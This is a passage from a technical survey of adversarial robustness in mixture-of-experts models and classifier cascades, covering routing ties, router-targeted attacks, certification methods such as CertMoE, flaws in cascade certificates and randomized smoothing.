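The √E advantage depends on the data. Puigcerver and colleagues give a counterexample in which the second expert's inputs are the negatives of the first's but have the same targets. In one dimension, inputs of 1 and −1 might both have target 1. The experts x and −x each fit their own point, while the best linear model is zero everywhere, so it is flatter than either expert but fits neither point. The comparison also fixes the assignment of inputs to experts in advance, which removes the routing term, so the advantage applies within each expert's region and not across the switch between them.

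### How much of the space lies near a tie

Whether jumps matter in practice depends partly on how often inputs come close to them. The set of kept experts can change where scores tie, and Tran Huu and colleagues classify these ties by the number of experts involved. In a tie of order n, n + 1 experts have equal scores at the threshold between kept and discarded. Each equality removes one dimension, so in a space of D dimensions, order-1 ties lie on planes of dimension D − 1 and order-2 ties lie on the intersections of these planes, which have dimension D − 2.

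All these sets have zero volume, but the region within a small distance ε of them does not. Tran Huu and colleagues bound the share of a ball of radius R that lies within ε of an order-n tie. The leading term of their bound is

N · (ω_{D−n} · ω_n/ω_D) · (ε/R)ⁿ

where N is the number of possible sets of n + 1 tied experts and ω_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. For one tie plane, N = 1, n = 1 and ω₁ = 2. In 1,000 dimensions the ratio ω₉₉₉/ω₁₀₀₀ is about 12.6. With ε/R = 0.001, the share is 12.6 · 2 · 0.001, or about 2.5%. In three dimensions it would be 0.15%.

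The share grows with dimension because most points of a high-dimensional ball are close to any given plane through its centre. In a 1,000-dimensional ball of radius R, a typical point is only about R/√1000, or 0.03R, from such a plane.

For one order-2 tie, between three experts, the leading term with the same figures is 0.05%, fifty times smaller than for one plane. The main geometric result is that as ε/R shrinks, ties between two experts account for nearly all of the region near a switch. But 32 experts form 496 pairs and 4,960 triples, so at ε/R = 0.001 the total for order 1 is only about five times the total for order 2.

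The totals also show how loose the bound can be. For 496 planes, it gives 496 · 2.5%, or about 1,250% of the ball, even though the true share can't exceed 100%. The bound is loose because the sum counts overlaps repeatedly and includes parts of planes where the tied experts are far from the threshold. It is informative only when ε/R is below about 0.00008.

The volume of a ball is a poor substitute for the distribution of real inputs, because a model's vectors aren't spread evenly through a ball and training determines where the tie planes lie relative to them. If a tie plane passes 0.1R from the centre instead of through it, the share of the ball near it falls from 2.5% to less than 0.02%. The calculation shows that a large share of inputs could lie near a switch in high dimensions, but only measurements on a trained model can show how many do.

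Tran Huu and colleagues also study inputs that drift at random. They model the drift as Brownian motion, the limit of many small independent random steps. They prove that the path eventually leaves its region and that, with probability 1, it first leaves at a tie between exactly two experts. The path almost surely avoids ties among three or more experts, just as a Brownian path in a plane eventually crosses a given line but almost surely never hits a given point.

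If the nearest tie plane is at distance r and the drift is equally strong in all directions, the probability of a switch by time t is at least 2(1 − Φ(r/√t)), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. For r = 1, this lower bound is 32% by time 1 and 62% by time 4.

An attacker does much better than a random path. In 1,000 dimensions, a random path is typically √1000, or about 32, from its starting point by time 1, while a step of length 1 in the right direction is certain to reach the nearest tie. Attackers can also look for a tie where the two experts disagree strongly, not just the first one they meet. The random model is therefore useful for studying noise but not attacks, and Tran Huu and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial perturbations may behave differently.

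### Making the routing continuous

Several designs remove the jumps. According to Tran Huu and colleagues, SMEAR merges the experts and Soft MoE mixes tokens across experts, but both methods let later tokens influence how the model processes earlier ones, so they don't suit models that generate text one token at a time. ReMoE replaces the top-k rule with a continuous one but requires training the router from scratch.

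One method keeps the top-k rule but adds experts that narrowly miss the cut. If an expert's score z is less than ε below the lowest score in the top k, the router includes that expert too, but multiplies its unnormalised weight exp(z) by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is 0 when the gap is ε and rises smoothly to 1 as the gap closes. At a tie, both experts are fully included, so swapping their ranks does not change the output.

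In the earlier example, the layer's output jumped from 0.42 to −0.12 when the third expert replaced the second. With smoothing, both experts contribute at the tie, where the output is 0.12. If ε = 0.5 and the factor rises linearly, the output falls from 0.46 to −0.18 as the third expert's score goes from 0.5 below the second's to 0.5 above it. The label still changes, but only after the margin has become small, and a smaller ε makes the change more abrupt.

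The width ε adjusts during training so that the router uses about half an extra expert per token on average. A top-2 model then uses 2.5 experts instead of 2, which adds a quarter more expert computation. Tran Huu and colleagues tested smoothing on a four-layer image model with 32 experts by moving an input across a tie chosen for its large jump in output. With top-4 routing, the outputs on the two sides differed however small the step was, while with smoothing the difference shrank to zero as the step did.

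They also trained language models with 16 experts on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested them on ordinary text and on text altered by an attack. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better:

| Routing | Ordinary text | Attacked text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-2 | 35.52 | 44.18 | 24.4% |
| Smoothed in training and use | 34.35 | 42.85 | 24.7% |
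| Smoothed in training, top-2 in use | 34.62 | 43.18 | 24.7% |

The smoothed model predicts both clean and attacked text better, but the attack raises perplexity by about the same percentage in all three rows, so the gain on attacked text looks like a general improvement in prediction rather than greater robustness. For the model in the last row, the researchers gradually reduced the smoothing to zero during training. Its output can jump again, yet it keeps about three quarters of the gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from easier training. The attack did not target the router, so the experiment doesn't show whether smoothing helps against an attack that does.

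### Attacks that change the routing

Experiments by Puigcerver and colleagues provide the clearest early evidence that routing need not make a model fragile. They compared a dense image model with a sparse version in which every second feed-forward layer had 32 experts and used two per token. After training on a large private image collection and then on ImageNet, the dense model misclassified 19.3% of unaltered ImageNet images and the sparse one 17.8%. They then attacked both models with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that increase the model's error while keeping each pixel within a fixed limit. The sparse model had the lower error over a wide range of limits, and still did after both models had trained on attacked images.

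The sparse model used more compute than the dense model in this comparison, about 12.4 billion operations per image versus 8.9 billion. A larger dense model roughly matched the sparse model's results but needed 17.9 billion.

The attacks often changed which experts the model used. Puigcerver and colleagues measured this change for each token as the fraction of all experts chosen before or after the attack that were chosen only before or only after it. Replacing one of two experts gives a change of 2/3. In one layer, the average change reached nearly 0.2 under PGD and about 0.5 under AutoPGD, a stronger version that adjusts its step size. If each affected token exchanged one of its two experts, an average of 0.5 would mean that three in four tokens were affected. The sparse model still kept its advantage under AutoPGD.

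Puigcerver and colleagues suggest that experts give similar outputs near a tie, which would make the factor Eⱼ − Eᵢ in the jump small. Their experiments measured the model's errors and routing but not how much the experts disagreed at ties, so this remains a hypothesis. The jump would also be small if the replaced experts had little weight, and later layers might reduce the effect of a larger jump. In their ImageNet experiments, models with more than two experts all had about the same accuracy under attack, which fits the idea that many experts are redundant.

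The choice of attack is another reason for caution, because PGD follows the gradient, which describes the model with its current experts and contains no information about what lies beyond the next tie. PGD could therefore cross many harmless ties and miss a harmful one nearby. Puigcerver and colleagues tried to attack the router by overloading some of its experts, which gave the attacker no significant advantage, but they did not search for ties with large jumps.

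Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, show how much the target of the attack can matter. They trained models with four experts and designed each perturbation in one of three ways. It could aim at the whole model, at the experts while the routing weights stayed fixed, or at the router while the experts received the original image. In every case, they then applied the finished perturbation to the whole model. The limit per pixel was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The table gives accuracy:

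| Data set and attack | No attack | Aimed at whole model | Aimed at experts | Aimed at router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 92.14% | 52.54% | 3.11% | 54.67% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 92.14% | 14.25% | 2.95% | 55.2% |
| TinyImageNet, PGD | 82.05% | 34.53% | 29.21% | 59% |
| TinyImageNet, AutoAttack | 82.05% | 14.24% | 26.11% | 58.95% |

One study concludes that the experts are much more vulnerable than the router. Attacks on the router still reduced accuracy by 23 to 37 percentage points, but some of this loss may come from the experts, because they also received the altered image in the final test.

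The first row also shows that the attack on the whole model was weak. It left 52.54% accuracy, while perturbations found by attacking the experts left only 3.11%. Those perturbations were within the same limit, so an attacker targeting the whole model could have used them too. The attack therefore missed successful perturbations for about half of the test images, and searching through the router seems to have hindered it. The same problem may have affected the PGD and AutoPGD results of Puigcerver and colleagues, although their model was much larger and had a different design. Their finding that sparse models are no less robust than dense ones would be more secure if attacks with fixed routing had confirmed it.

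Zhang, Xu and colleagues also found a weakness in adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images. If an attack makes the router switch experts, the new expert may have had little training against attacks. Accuracy sometimes dropped suddenly during training, which they attribute to such switches. They add a penalty for any change that the attack causes in the output of the expert with the second-largest weight. With top-1 routing on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 53.74% to 69.09%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 79.08% to 77.81%. The PGD figures are upper limits on robust accuracy, and the first table shows how far above the true value such a figure can be. The penalty still targets the right quantity, because a switch does less damage if the new expert's output remains accurate under attack.

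*Robust Experts* (Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues, 2025) replaced parts of convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, with layers of experts and tested them on CIFAR-100. The expert layers improved robustness modestly after ordinary training and more after adversarial training. Adding a second expert layer to one near the end of the network brought no consistent benefit. With adversarial training, robustness rose with the number of experts up to about eight and then declined, perhaps because routing left each expert with too few training images.

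Pavlitska and colleagues found that the router in some of their models sent most inputs to a few experts, despite a training term meant to spread inputs evenly. In these models, some individual experts were more robust when used alone for every input than the complete model with its router. The researchers attribute this to the extra adversarial training that the overused experts received. Using a single expert also removes every switching surface from the layer, which may have contributed.

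### Making the router more stable

A router changes its choice less often if the gaps between its scores are large compared with how fast they can shrink. *L2R* (Yang, Togo and colleagues, 2026) redesigns the score with this in mind. An ordinary linear score is the length of the token's vector times the length of the expert's vector wᵢ times the cosine of the angle between them, plus an optional constant bᵢ. The score can therefore be large just because either vector is long. L2R first maps the token's vector to one with fewer numbers, by default only two. It then limits how much the new vector's length can affect the score, reduces the influence of the length of the expert's vector, and keeps the cosine.

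The Lipschitz bound derived for the new score requires the shortened vector to have some minimum length, because near zero length a tiny change can reverse the vector's direction and change the cosine abruptly. Even with a small Lipschitz constant, judging how stable the routing is requires knowing the gaps between scores, just as judging a classifier's robustness requires knowing its margin.

A direct test is to disturb the router's input and count the changes. The researchers trained language models with 64 experts per layer, eight of them active, and added random noise with standard deviation 0.02 to each router's input. The table shows how often the highest-scoring expert stayed the same, and the average overlap between the sets of eight experts before and after:

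| Router | Same top expert | Overlap of the eight experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear | 97.44% | 96.79% |
| Linear with the new score | 98.53% | 98.05% |
| L2R without the new score | 67.34% | 83.11% |
| L2R | 98.47% | 99.15% |

The overlap is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either, so exchanging one of eight experts gives 7/9, or 78%. If no token exchanged more than one expert, about 14% of tokens changed an expert with the ordinary router and about 4% with L2R. This reduction is worthwhile, but much smaller than the difference between L2R and the third row. That row is a stripped-down version of L2R whose low stability comes from combining two-dimensional routing with the old score.

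Small rates in each layer also add up, because the model has 16 layers with experts. If changes in different layers were independent, about a third of all tokens would get a new top expert in at least one layer with the ordinary router, and about a fifth with L2R. These estimates are for random noise, so they don't give an upper bound on what an attacker could do.

Yang, Togo and colleagues also report that with L2R, the gap between the two highest scores was below 0.2 for 70% of tokens, compared with 94% for an earlier router that uses only the cosine. These percentages don't show how many tokens are close to a jump, because a tie between the first and second expert doesn't affect which experts are selected when the model keeps eight, and a gap of 0.2 isn't comparable between scores on different scales.

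### Certifying the experts that an attacker can reach

Requiring every layer of a deep model to keep its exact set of experts is usually too strict. *CertMoE* instead certifies the larger pool of experts mentioned earlier, then certifies the answer of a reduced model limited to that pool.

The method works on copies of a text, each with a random fifth of its words masked. For each copy, it counts how many tokens use each expert and records the K experts with the highest counts, where K is the number of experts the model uses per token. The pool consists of the Z experts recorded in the most copies.

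Suppose an attacker changes d of the words. Let Δ be the probability that a masked copy still shows at least one changed word. A copy that hides all the changed words is the same as before, so an expert's q can change by at most βΔ, where β is the largest probability of choosing that expert among the copies that show a change. No expert from outside can enter the top K if

lowest q among the original top K − highest q outside the pool > 2βΔ

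This condition has the same form as the selection certificate D, but uses shares of copies instead of confidences. A similar condition on the label frequencies then certifies the reduced model's answer.

The researchers tested the method on 100 film reviews with three open language models. For comparison, they used an existing certifier, RanMASK, which returns the most frequent label among masked copies and takes no account of routing. They then attacked every certified review within its certified number of word changes. Multiplying the reported rates out gives these counts:

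| Model | RanMASK: certified | RanMASK: refuted | With expert pool: certified | With expert pool: refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 94 | 31 | 64 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 89 | 35 | 44 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 94 | 34 | 38 | 0 |

The attacks refuted a third of certificates, which is far too many given that both methods were meant to fail with probability at most 10%. Adding the pool removes most of the false certificates, but it roughly doubles the running time and also removes some certificates that survived the attacks. For Phi-3.5-MoE, 60 of RanMASK's certificates were never refuted, while the pool method issued only 38.

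*CertMoE* attributes the refuted certificates to routing, arguing that certification methods assume a fixed sequence of computations. But a majority vote over masked copies can treat the model as a black box, so it doesn't need that assumption. A simpler explanation is that too few words were hidden. If each copy shows 80% of the words, a single changed word appears in about 80% of the copies. Without further assumptions, the model could mislabel all of these, and the remaining 20% can't form a majority. No method can then guarantee the label against even one changed word for every possible model, dense or sparse.

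The certificates therefore depend on estimates of quantities such as β, which describe how the model behaves on copies that show the changed words. The method estimates these quantities by sampling, but it can't sample a text that the attacker hasn't written yet. If the estimates are too low, the certificates can also be false for a dense model, which has no router. All three models in the experiment have routers, so the results don't separate the effect of routing from that of low estimates.

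The effect of the pool's size also points to a problem with the estimates. For Qwen1.5-MoE, which has 60 experts per layer and uses four per token, the results were:

| Experts in the pool | Reviews certified | Certificates refuted |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 64% | 6.25% |
| 24 | 69% | 44.93% |
| 36 | 84% | 48.19% |
| 48 | 93% | 40.86% |

The method certified no reviews when it required exactly the same experts. A larger pool should make certificates easier to issue but shouldn't make them false, because the second stage has to certify the reduced model whatever the pool. The jump from 6% to 45% suggests that this stage isn't sound, and that a small pool helps mainly by filtering out texts on which the model is unstable. The researchers chose the pool size on separate validation data, which is a reasonable way to tune a filter but can't guarantee that certificates are sound.

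The first stage also doesn't certify everything the second stage needs. The pool contains the experts used most over a whole sentence, averaged over masked copies. A single token can still use an expert outside the pool, and then the reduced model and the original may give different outputs. A sound version would have to certify the choice of experts for every token in every layer, and at that level *CertMoE* found that perturbations changed the selected experts for more than half of the tokens in two of the models.

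## Cascades of certified classifiers

A cascade selects a component by certificate instead of by confidence. It tries its components in order and uses the first that has a certificate at a chosen radius ε, or the last one if none does. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) built cascades of neural networks and reported the selected component's certificate as the cascade's own. Such a certificate can be false even when every component's certificates are true.

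### The appeal of a cascade

Wong and colleagues trained networks to minimise an upper bound on the error an attacker could cause. This training shrinks the weights so strongly that many become exactly zero, which leaves part of the network unused. They therefore added further networks, and trained each one only on the examples that no earlier network could certify. The table converts their error rates into accuracies, with ε limiting the change to each pixel:

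| Data set and network | Certified accuracy, one network | Claimed certified accuracy, cascade | Ordinary accuracy, one network | Ordinary accuracy, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1, small | 95.01% | 96.87% | 98.63% | 96.87% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3, small | 56.90% | 66.36% | 85.13% | 66.36% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, residual | 53.89% | 63.59% | 68.28% | 64.07% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, residual | 21.78% | 29.05% | 28.67% | 29.23% |

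The claimed certified accuracy rises in every row. Ordinary accuracy falls in the first three rows because the first network's prediction is sometimes correct but uncertified, and the cascade may then return a later network's prediction that is certified but wrong.

If the claims were true, a cascade would have an advantage over a vote. Suppose three components are each correct and certified on 30 of 100 test images, with no overlap between the three sets. The sound voting rule needs two certified votes per image, so it certifies no images, while a cascade could report all 90 as certified. Like a vote, a cascade uses only the components' labels and certificates, so each component can have its own certification method.

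### Why the certificate fails

Mangal and colleagues prove that a cascade of components with sound certificates can itself be unsound. A one-dimensional example with ε = 1 shows this. The first component has margin −x, so it returns A below 0 and B above. The second has margin 10 − x, so it returns A up to 10. Both have Lipschitz constant 1, and each one's certified radius equals the distance to its boundary.

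| Input | First component | Second component | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | A, radius 1.5 | A, radius 11.5 | A, certified by the first |
| 0.9 | B, radius 0.9 | A, radius 9.1 | A, certified by the second |
| 1.1 | B, radius 1.1 | A, radius 8.9 | B, certified by the first |

The inputs 0.9 and 1.1 are only 0.2 apart, and the cascade certifies that the label of each is constant within a distance of 1. Both certificates are false because the cascade's decision boundary is at x = 1, where its margin jumps from 9 to −1. Neither component has a boundary there. Every certificate the cascade issues for inputs between 0 and 2 is false, and all its others are true.

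The second component's certificate at 0.9 is correct for that component, but reporting it for the cascade wrongly assumes that the cascade will use the same component throughout the ball. A component's certificate guarantees that its label is constant nearby, but not that it or any other component will have a certificate at the same radius nearby. The certificates would hold for the cascade if someone could choose the component on the unaltered input and keep it for every altered version, but in use the cascade receives only the altered input and has to choose again.

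In this example, an earlier component gains a certificate for a different label as the input moves away from that component's boundary. An attack that looks for weak points near the components' boundaries would therefore search in the wrong direction.

The switch can also go the other way, when the selected component loses its certificate and a later one takes over. Suppose the second component returns B everywhere. At −1.5, the first component certifies A. At −0.9, it still returns A, but its radius is only 0.9, so the cascade passes the input on and returns B. Even a certificate from the first component can therefore be false for the cascade.

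### An attack aimed at the switch

To test how much this matters in practice, Mangal and colleagues attacked cascades that Wong and colleagues had trained and published. For an input x, the attack has three steps:

1. List the components that give x a different label from the cascade's, and add the last component.
2. For each listed component, search the ball of radius ε for a point where that component has a certificate and no earlier one does. The last component doesn't need a certificate, only a different label.
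3. Stop when a point changes the cascade's label.

The attack can skip the other components because their certificates are sound. If one of them had a certificate for a different label at a point within ε of x, it would have to predict that label at x too, but at x it predicts the same label as the cascade.

Computing certificates during the search is slow, so the attack uses a shortcut. It raises the listed component's score for its own label and pushes each earlier component's class scores towards equality, since a small margin usually means no certificate. The shortcut can miss successful attacks. On one MNIST cascade with ε = 0.3, it was about 70 times faster but left 7.67% accuracy, compared with 4.93% when the search used real certificates.

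The experiment covered 15 cascades, including these:

| Data set and limit | Best single network, certified | Cascade, claimed certified | Cascade, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 per pixel | 95.54% | 96.33% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 58.02% | 65.50% | 9.65% |
| MNIST, Euclidean 1.58 | 43.34% | 74.66% | 45.73% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per pixel | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% |
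| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 20.58% | 28.32% | 23.79% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 36/255 | 50.26% | 58.72% | 57.17% |

The attack refuted some certificates in all 15 cascades. The share ranged from 2.7% of the certificates on correctly labelled images to 88.9%.

The first row shows that adding components can make a classifier less robust. The cascade's first network, which is also the best single network, is correct and certified on 9,554 of the 10,000 test images. The five later networks raise the number of claimed certificates by 79, to 9,633. The attack refuted about 8,545 of these certificates, so at least about 8,466 of those came from the first network. On those images, the first network's label is provably constant within the permitted distance. The attack succeeded by removing the first network's certificate, so that a later network, trained on only a small share of difficult images,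 answered instead.

Mangal and colleagues conclude that a cascade's accuracy under attack is "almost always lower" than the certified accuracy of its best component. In their own results, it is lower for only 7 of the 15 cascades. All seven are among the eight MNIST cascades, and in one the difference is just 0.06 percentage points. For all seven CIFAR-10 cascades, accuracy under attack is higher.

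Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the cascade's robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound on the single network's. If the upper bound is below the lower bound, as in the first two rows, the cascade is certainly less robust, but if it is above, either could be more robust. The CIFAR-10 results therefore show that the robust accuracy claimed for the cascades was too high, but not whether the cascades are more or less robust than their best components.

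The attack also didn't cover the best CIFAR-10 result that Wong and colleagues reported at 2/255, a claimed 63.59% for the cascade of residual networks. The published version of that cascade contained only one network, so there was no switch between networks to attack. The claim has no valid proof, and no one has used an attack to measure how far it is from the true figure.

### Certifying twice the radius

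A cascade with Lipschitz certificates can be repaired by demanding a larger radius. Suppose the first component has margin m and Lipschitz constant L, and its certified radius m/L at x is at least 2ε. At any point within ε of x, the margin is at least m − Lε, so the certified radius is at least

(m − Lε)/L = m/L − ε ≥ ε

The first component therefore has a certificate at radius ε everywhere in the ball, so the cascade always selects it there. That component's label is constant in the ball, so the cascade's label is constant too.

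The argument works for any certificate whose radius shrinks by at most the distance moved. Exact robust radii have this property, but soundness doesn't guarantee it. A certifier that uses approximations might certify a ball of radius 2ε and then fail to certify a smaller ball inside it, so the cascade could still switch.

For other inputs, we can calculate how far the cascade is sure to keep the same component. Let rᵢ be the certified radius of component i at x, and suppose the cascade selects component k because it has a certificate. The cascade keeps using component k within distance

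D = the smallest of r_k − ε and the values ε − rᵢ for all earlier components i

At x = 0.9 in the example, r₂ − ε is 8.1 and ε − r₁ is 0.1, so D = 0.1, which is the cascade's true robust radius. For D to reach ε, the selected component must have a radius of at least 2ε, and every earlier component must have a radius of zero. In practice, only the first component can pass this test, so the repaired cascade certifies no more inputs than that component does alone.

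Later components can contribute if we allow the cascade to switch components when this doesn't change the label. Suppose component k has a certified radius of at least 2ε at x, and all earlier components give x the same label as component k, with or without certificates. The cascade's label is then constant within ε of x. At any point in this ball, component k has a certificate, so the cascade selects either component k or an earlier component that also has one. If it selects an earlier component, that component's certificate covers x, so it returns the label it gives x, which is also component k's label.

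In the one-dimensional example, the rule that requires the first component to certify 2ε covers inputs at or below −2 and at or above 2. The extended rule also covers inputs between −2 and 0, where both components return A and the second has a radius above 10. It rejects 0.9 because the first component returns B there. Apart from points on a boundary, the extended rule covers exactly the inputs whose true robust radius is at least 1.

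The extended rule still can't certify a correct answer where the first component is wrong, even though a cascade adds later components partly to correct such mistakes. A new certificate also can't make a fragile cascade robust. For the MNIST cascade whose accuracy fell to 11.17%, no sound method can certify correct answers on more than that share of the test images. Raising that limit would require different components, such as networks trained to be robust at 2ε.

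### Building a robust classifier from barely robust ones

The doubled radius also appears in a theorem about cascades. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) proves that a training method that produces classifiers robust on only 10% of inputs can be used to produce one that is robust on 90%, provided the method meets certain conditions.

Let γ be the radius at which the final classifier should be robust. Each component in the cascade outputs a label at a point z only if that label is constant within γ of z, and abstains otherwise. This is an idealised certificate at radius γ. The algorithm trains the first component on ordinary data and each later component on inputs where an attacker could make every earlier component abstain.

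Suppose that in every round the new component is robust at radius 2γ on at least a share β of the inputs it was trained for. By the argument above, it then answers throughout the γ-ball around each of those inputs. The share of inputs on which no component is robust at 2γ therefore shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − β per round. To bring the final share of inputs on which an attack succeeds down to η, the theorem uses

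T = ln(2/η)/β

rounds, and allows each component to mislabel at most βη/2 of the unaltered inputs from its own round. With β = 0.1 and η = 0.1, this means 30 rounds and an error of at most 0.5% per component. After 30 rounds, 0.9³⁰ or about 4% of inputs remain without a robust component. The components' own mistakes add at most 5%, so the total is below the target of 10%.

Mangal and colleagues list this construction among the cascades they criticise, but their counterexample doesn't refute the theorem. If a component answers at a point within γ of x, it must return the same label there as at x. The cascade can therefore return a wrong label near x only if some component mislabels x or all components abstain, and the theorem's conditions keep both cases rare. In the one-dimensional example, if A is the correct label at 0.9, the first component is already wrong on the unaltered input. The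 theorem limits how often this happens across all inputs but doesn't certify any particular input.

The conditions are hard to meet, because an error of 0.5% would be low even on ordinary data, and each round concentrates on inputs where the earlier components failed. Blum and colleagues show that a second layer of boosting raises the limit to β/6, or about 1.7% in the example. They also assume that a perfectly robust way to label the data exists.

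They also prove that robustness at radius γ is not enough when β is at most one half. Their counterexample has infinitely many pairs of inputs, and an attacker can move either member of a pair to a shared midpoint. Only one member of each pair occurs in the data, and a robust classifier must give the midpoint that member's label. A classifier that guesses each midpoint's label at random makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs and is robust on half of them on average. But the training data contain no information about pairs that haven't appeared, so no method can reliably do better. If β is above one half, standard boosting works with robustness at γ alone. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) restates the theorem and still requires the larger radius.

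For neural networks, Blum and colleagues suggest training a network to be robust at 2γ, keeping only the training examples on which it is not, and repeating with a new network. Wong and colleagues followed nearly the same procedure but trained and checked their networks at the target radius instead of 2γ. Blum and colleagues leave open the empirical question of whether existing training methods can keep making progress at 2γ in each round.

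### Several certificates for one model

Taking the first available certificate, like taking the largest of several radii, is sound if all the certificates apply to the same classifier. The choice of method then affects only the proof, so the label can't change just because a different method certifies a nearby input.

*It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* applies this to a classifier that returns the most frequent label among many noisy copies of an input. Three formulas turn the frequencies of the top two labels into a certified radius, and each gives the largest radius on some images. On ImageNet, with noise of standard deviation 1, they did so on 66%, 28% and 6% of images. Keeping the largest radius for each image gave a median of 1.59, compared with 1.57 for the best single formula. The gain is small, but it adds almost no computing time, because nearly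 all of that time is spent classifying the noisy copies and the three formulas use the same results.

All three formulas start from the same bounds on the true frequencies, which fail with a probability of at most 0.1%. When the bounds hold, all three radii are valid, so taking the largest doesn't increase the probability of a false certificate. If each formula used its own noisy copies, the error probabilities could add up.

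Recent work continues to use cascades in this form. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, run several verifiers on one fixed network, starting with the cheapest and stopping at the first success. A verifier here is a method that tries to prove that no permitted change alters the label. In an MNIST experiment, they combined a fast verifier based on linear programming with a slower one that usually gives tighter bounds:

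| Method | Inputs certified | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast verifier alone | 14% | not stated |
| Slow verifier alone | 22% | 156 minutes |
| Fast, then slow | 36% | 72 minutes |

The cascade saves time because the slow verifier runs only on inputs that the fast one can't certify. The increase from 22% to 36% is more surprising, since the slow verifier is tighter and should certify everything the fast one does. The percentages imply that the two verifiers certified entirely different inputs. Maleki and colleagues explain that the slow verifier often fails to finish its optimisation, so part of the gain comes from the fast verifier certifying inputs on which the slow one didn't finish. All the certificates remain valid, and the combined 36% is below 48%, the paper's upper bound on this network's robust accuracy.

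Verifiers can also divide the work on a single input. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) treats each rival class separately and certifies an input once at least one verifier has ruled out each rival. For example, suppose two verifiers compute these upper bounds on how far a rival's score could exceed that of the correct class A within the ball:

| Verifier | Bound for class B | Bound for class C |
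|---|---|---|
| First | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.05 | −0.3 |

A negative bound rules out the rival. The first verifier rules out B and the second rules out C, so together they prove that the label stays A, though neither can certify the input alone. This is valid because both verifiers bound the scores of the same network. If the two rows described different networks, neither network would have a certificate, and we could conclude nothing about a cascade of the two.

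## Adding noise to smooth the whole ensemble

Selection rules and cascades can change their output abruptly because a small change in the input may change which component determines the output. Randomized smoothing doesn't require locating these switches. It uses the finished ensemble as a black box to classify many noisy copies of the input, then returns the most frequent label. The resulting classifier has a certified radius no matter how irregular the ensemble is.

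### How randomized smoothing certifies a label

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard guarantee. Take any classifier f, called the base classifier, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input x. The smoothed classifier returns the label that f is most likely to give the noisy input. Let pA be the probability of that label and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed label is then constant within a Euclidean distance of

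R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

For example, let σ = 0.5, pA = 0.8 and pB = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, the radius is 0.25 · 2.12 = 0.53. If we know only that pA = 0.8, the runner-up could have all of the remaining 0.2. The formula then simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(pA), which gives a radius of 0.42.

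Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify a few noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Classify many fresh copies, typically 100,000, and count how often the candidate appears.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on pA that holds with a chosen confidence, typically 99.9%.
4. If the bound exceeds ½, return the candidate with radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

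If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate label, the lower bound on pA is about 0.897. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.63, slightly less than the 0.64 that an exact pA of 0.9 would give.

The number of copies also limits the certified radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on pA is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. That is the largest radius 100,000 copies can certify, even for a base classifier that returns the same label everywhere.

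### Why jumps in the base classifier don't matter

The theorem assumes nothing about f, which may even be random. To see why, consider a perturbation of length d in a fixed direction and suppose there are two classes. All we know is that f returns A with probability pA when the noise is centred on x. Cohen and colleagues ask which classifier with this property returns A least often when the noise is centred on the perturbed input. The worst one has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation, and even that one still returns A with probability

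Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

This exceeds ½ as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.3 can't reduce the probability of A below 75%. A jump in f has no special effect. The noisy copies of two nearby inputs have almost the same distribution, so f gives them almost the same mix of labels.

The formula is also an instance of the basic certificate m/L. According to Cohen and colleagues, later work showed that if p(x) is the probability of a label under noise, the score Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. The margin between two such scores therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/σ, and dividing Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) by 2/σ gives R. Smoothing provides a Lipschitz constant that we know in advance, even if the original classifier had none.

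One ensemble switches at x = 0.5 between the constant components P and Q, whose margins are +0.4 and −0.4. At x = 0.51 its margin is still 0.4, although the boundary is only 0.01 away. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the ensemble returns A for only 54% of the noisy copies, and the certified radius is 0.01, exactly the distance to the boundary. Noise also corrects the certificate for the one-dimensional cascade, which was wrongly given a radius of 1 at x = 1.1. With σ = 0.5, the cascade returns B for 58% of the copies, and the certified radius is the true distance of 0.1.

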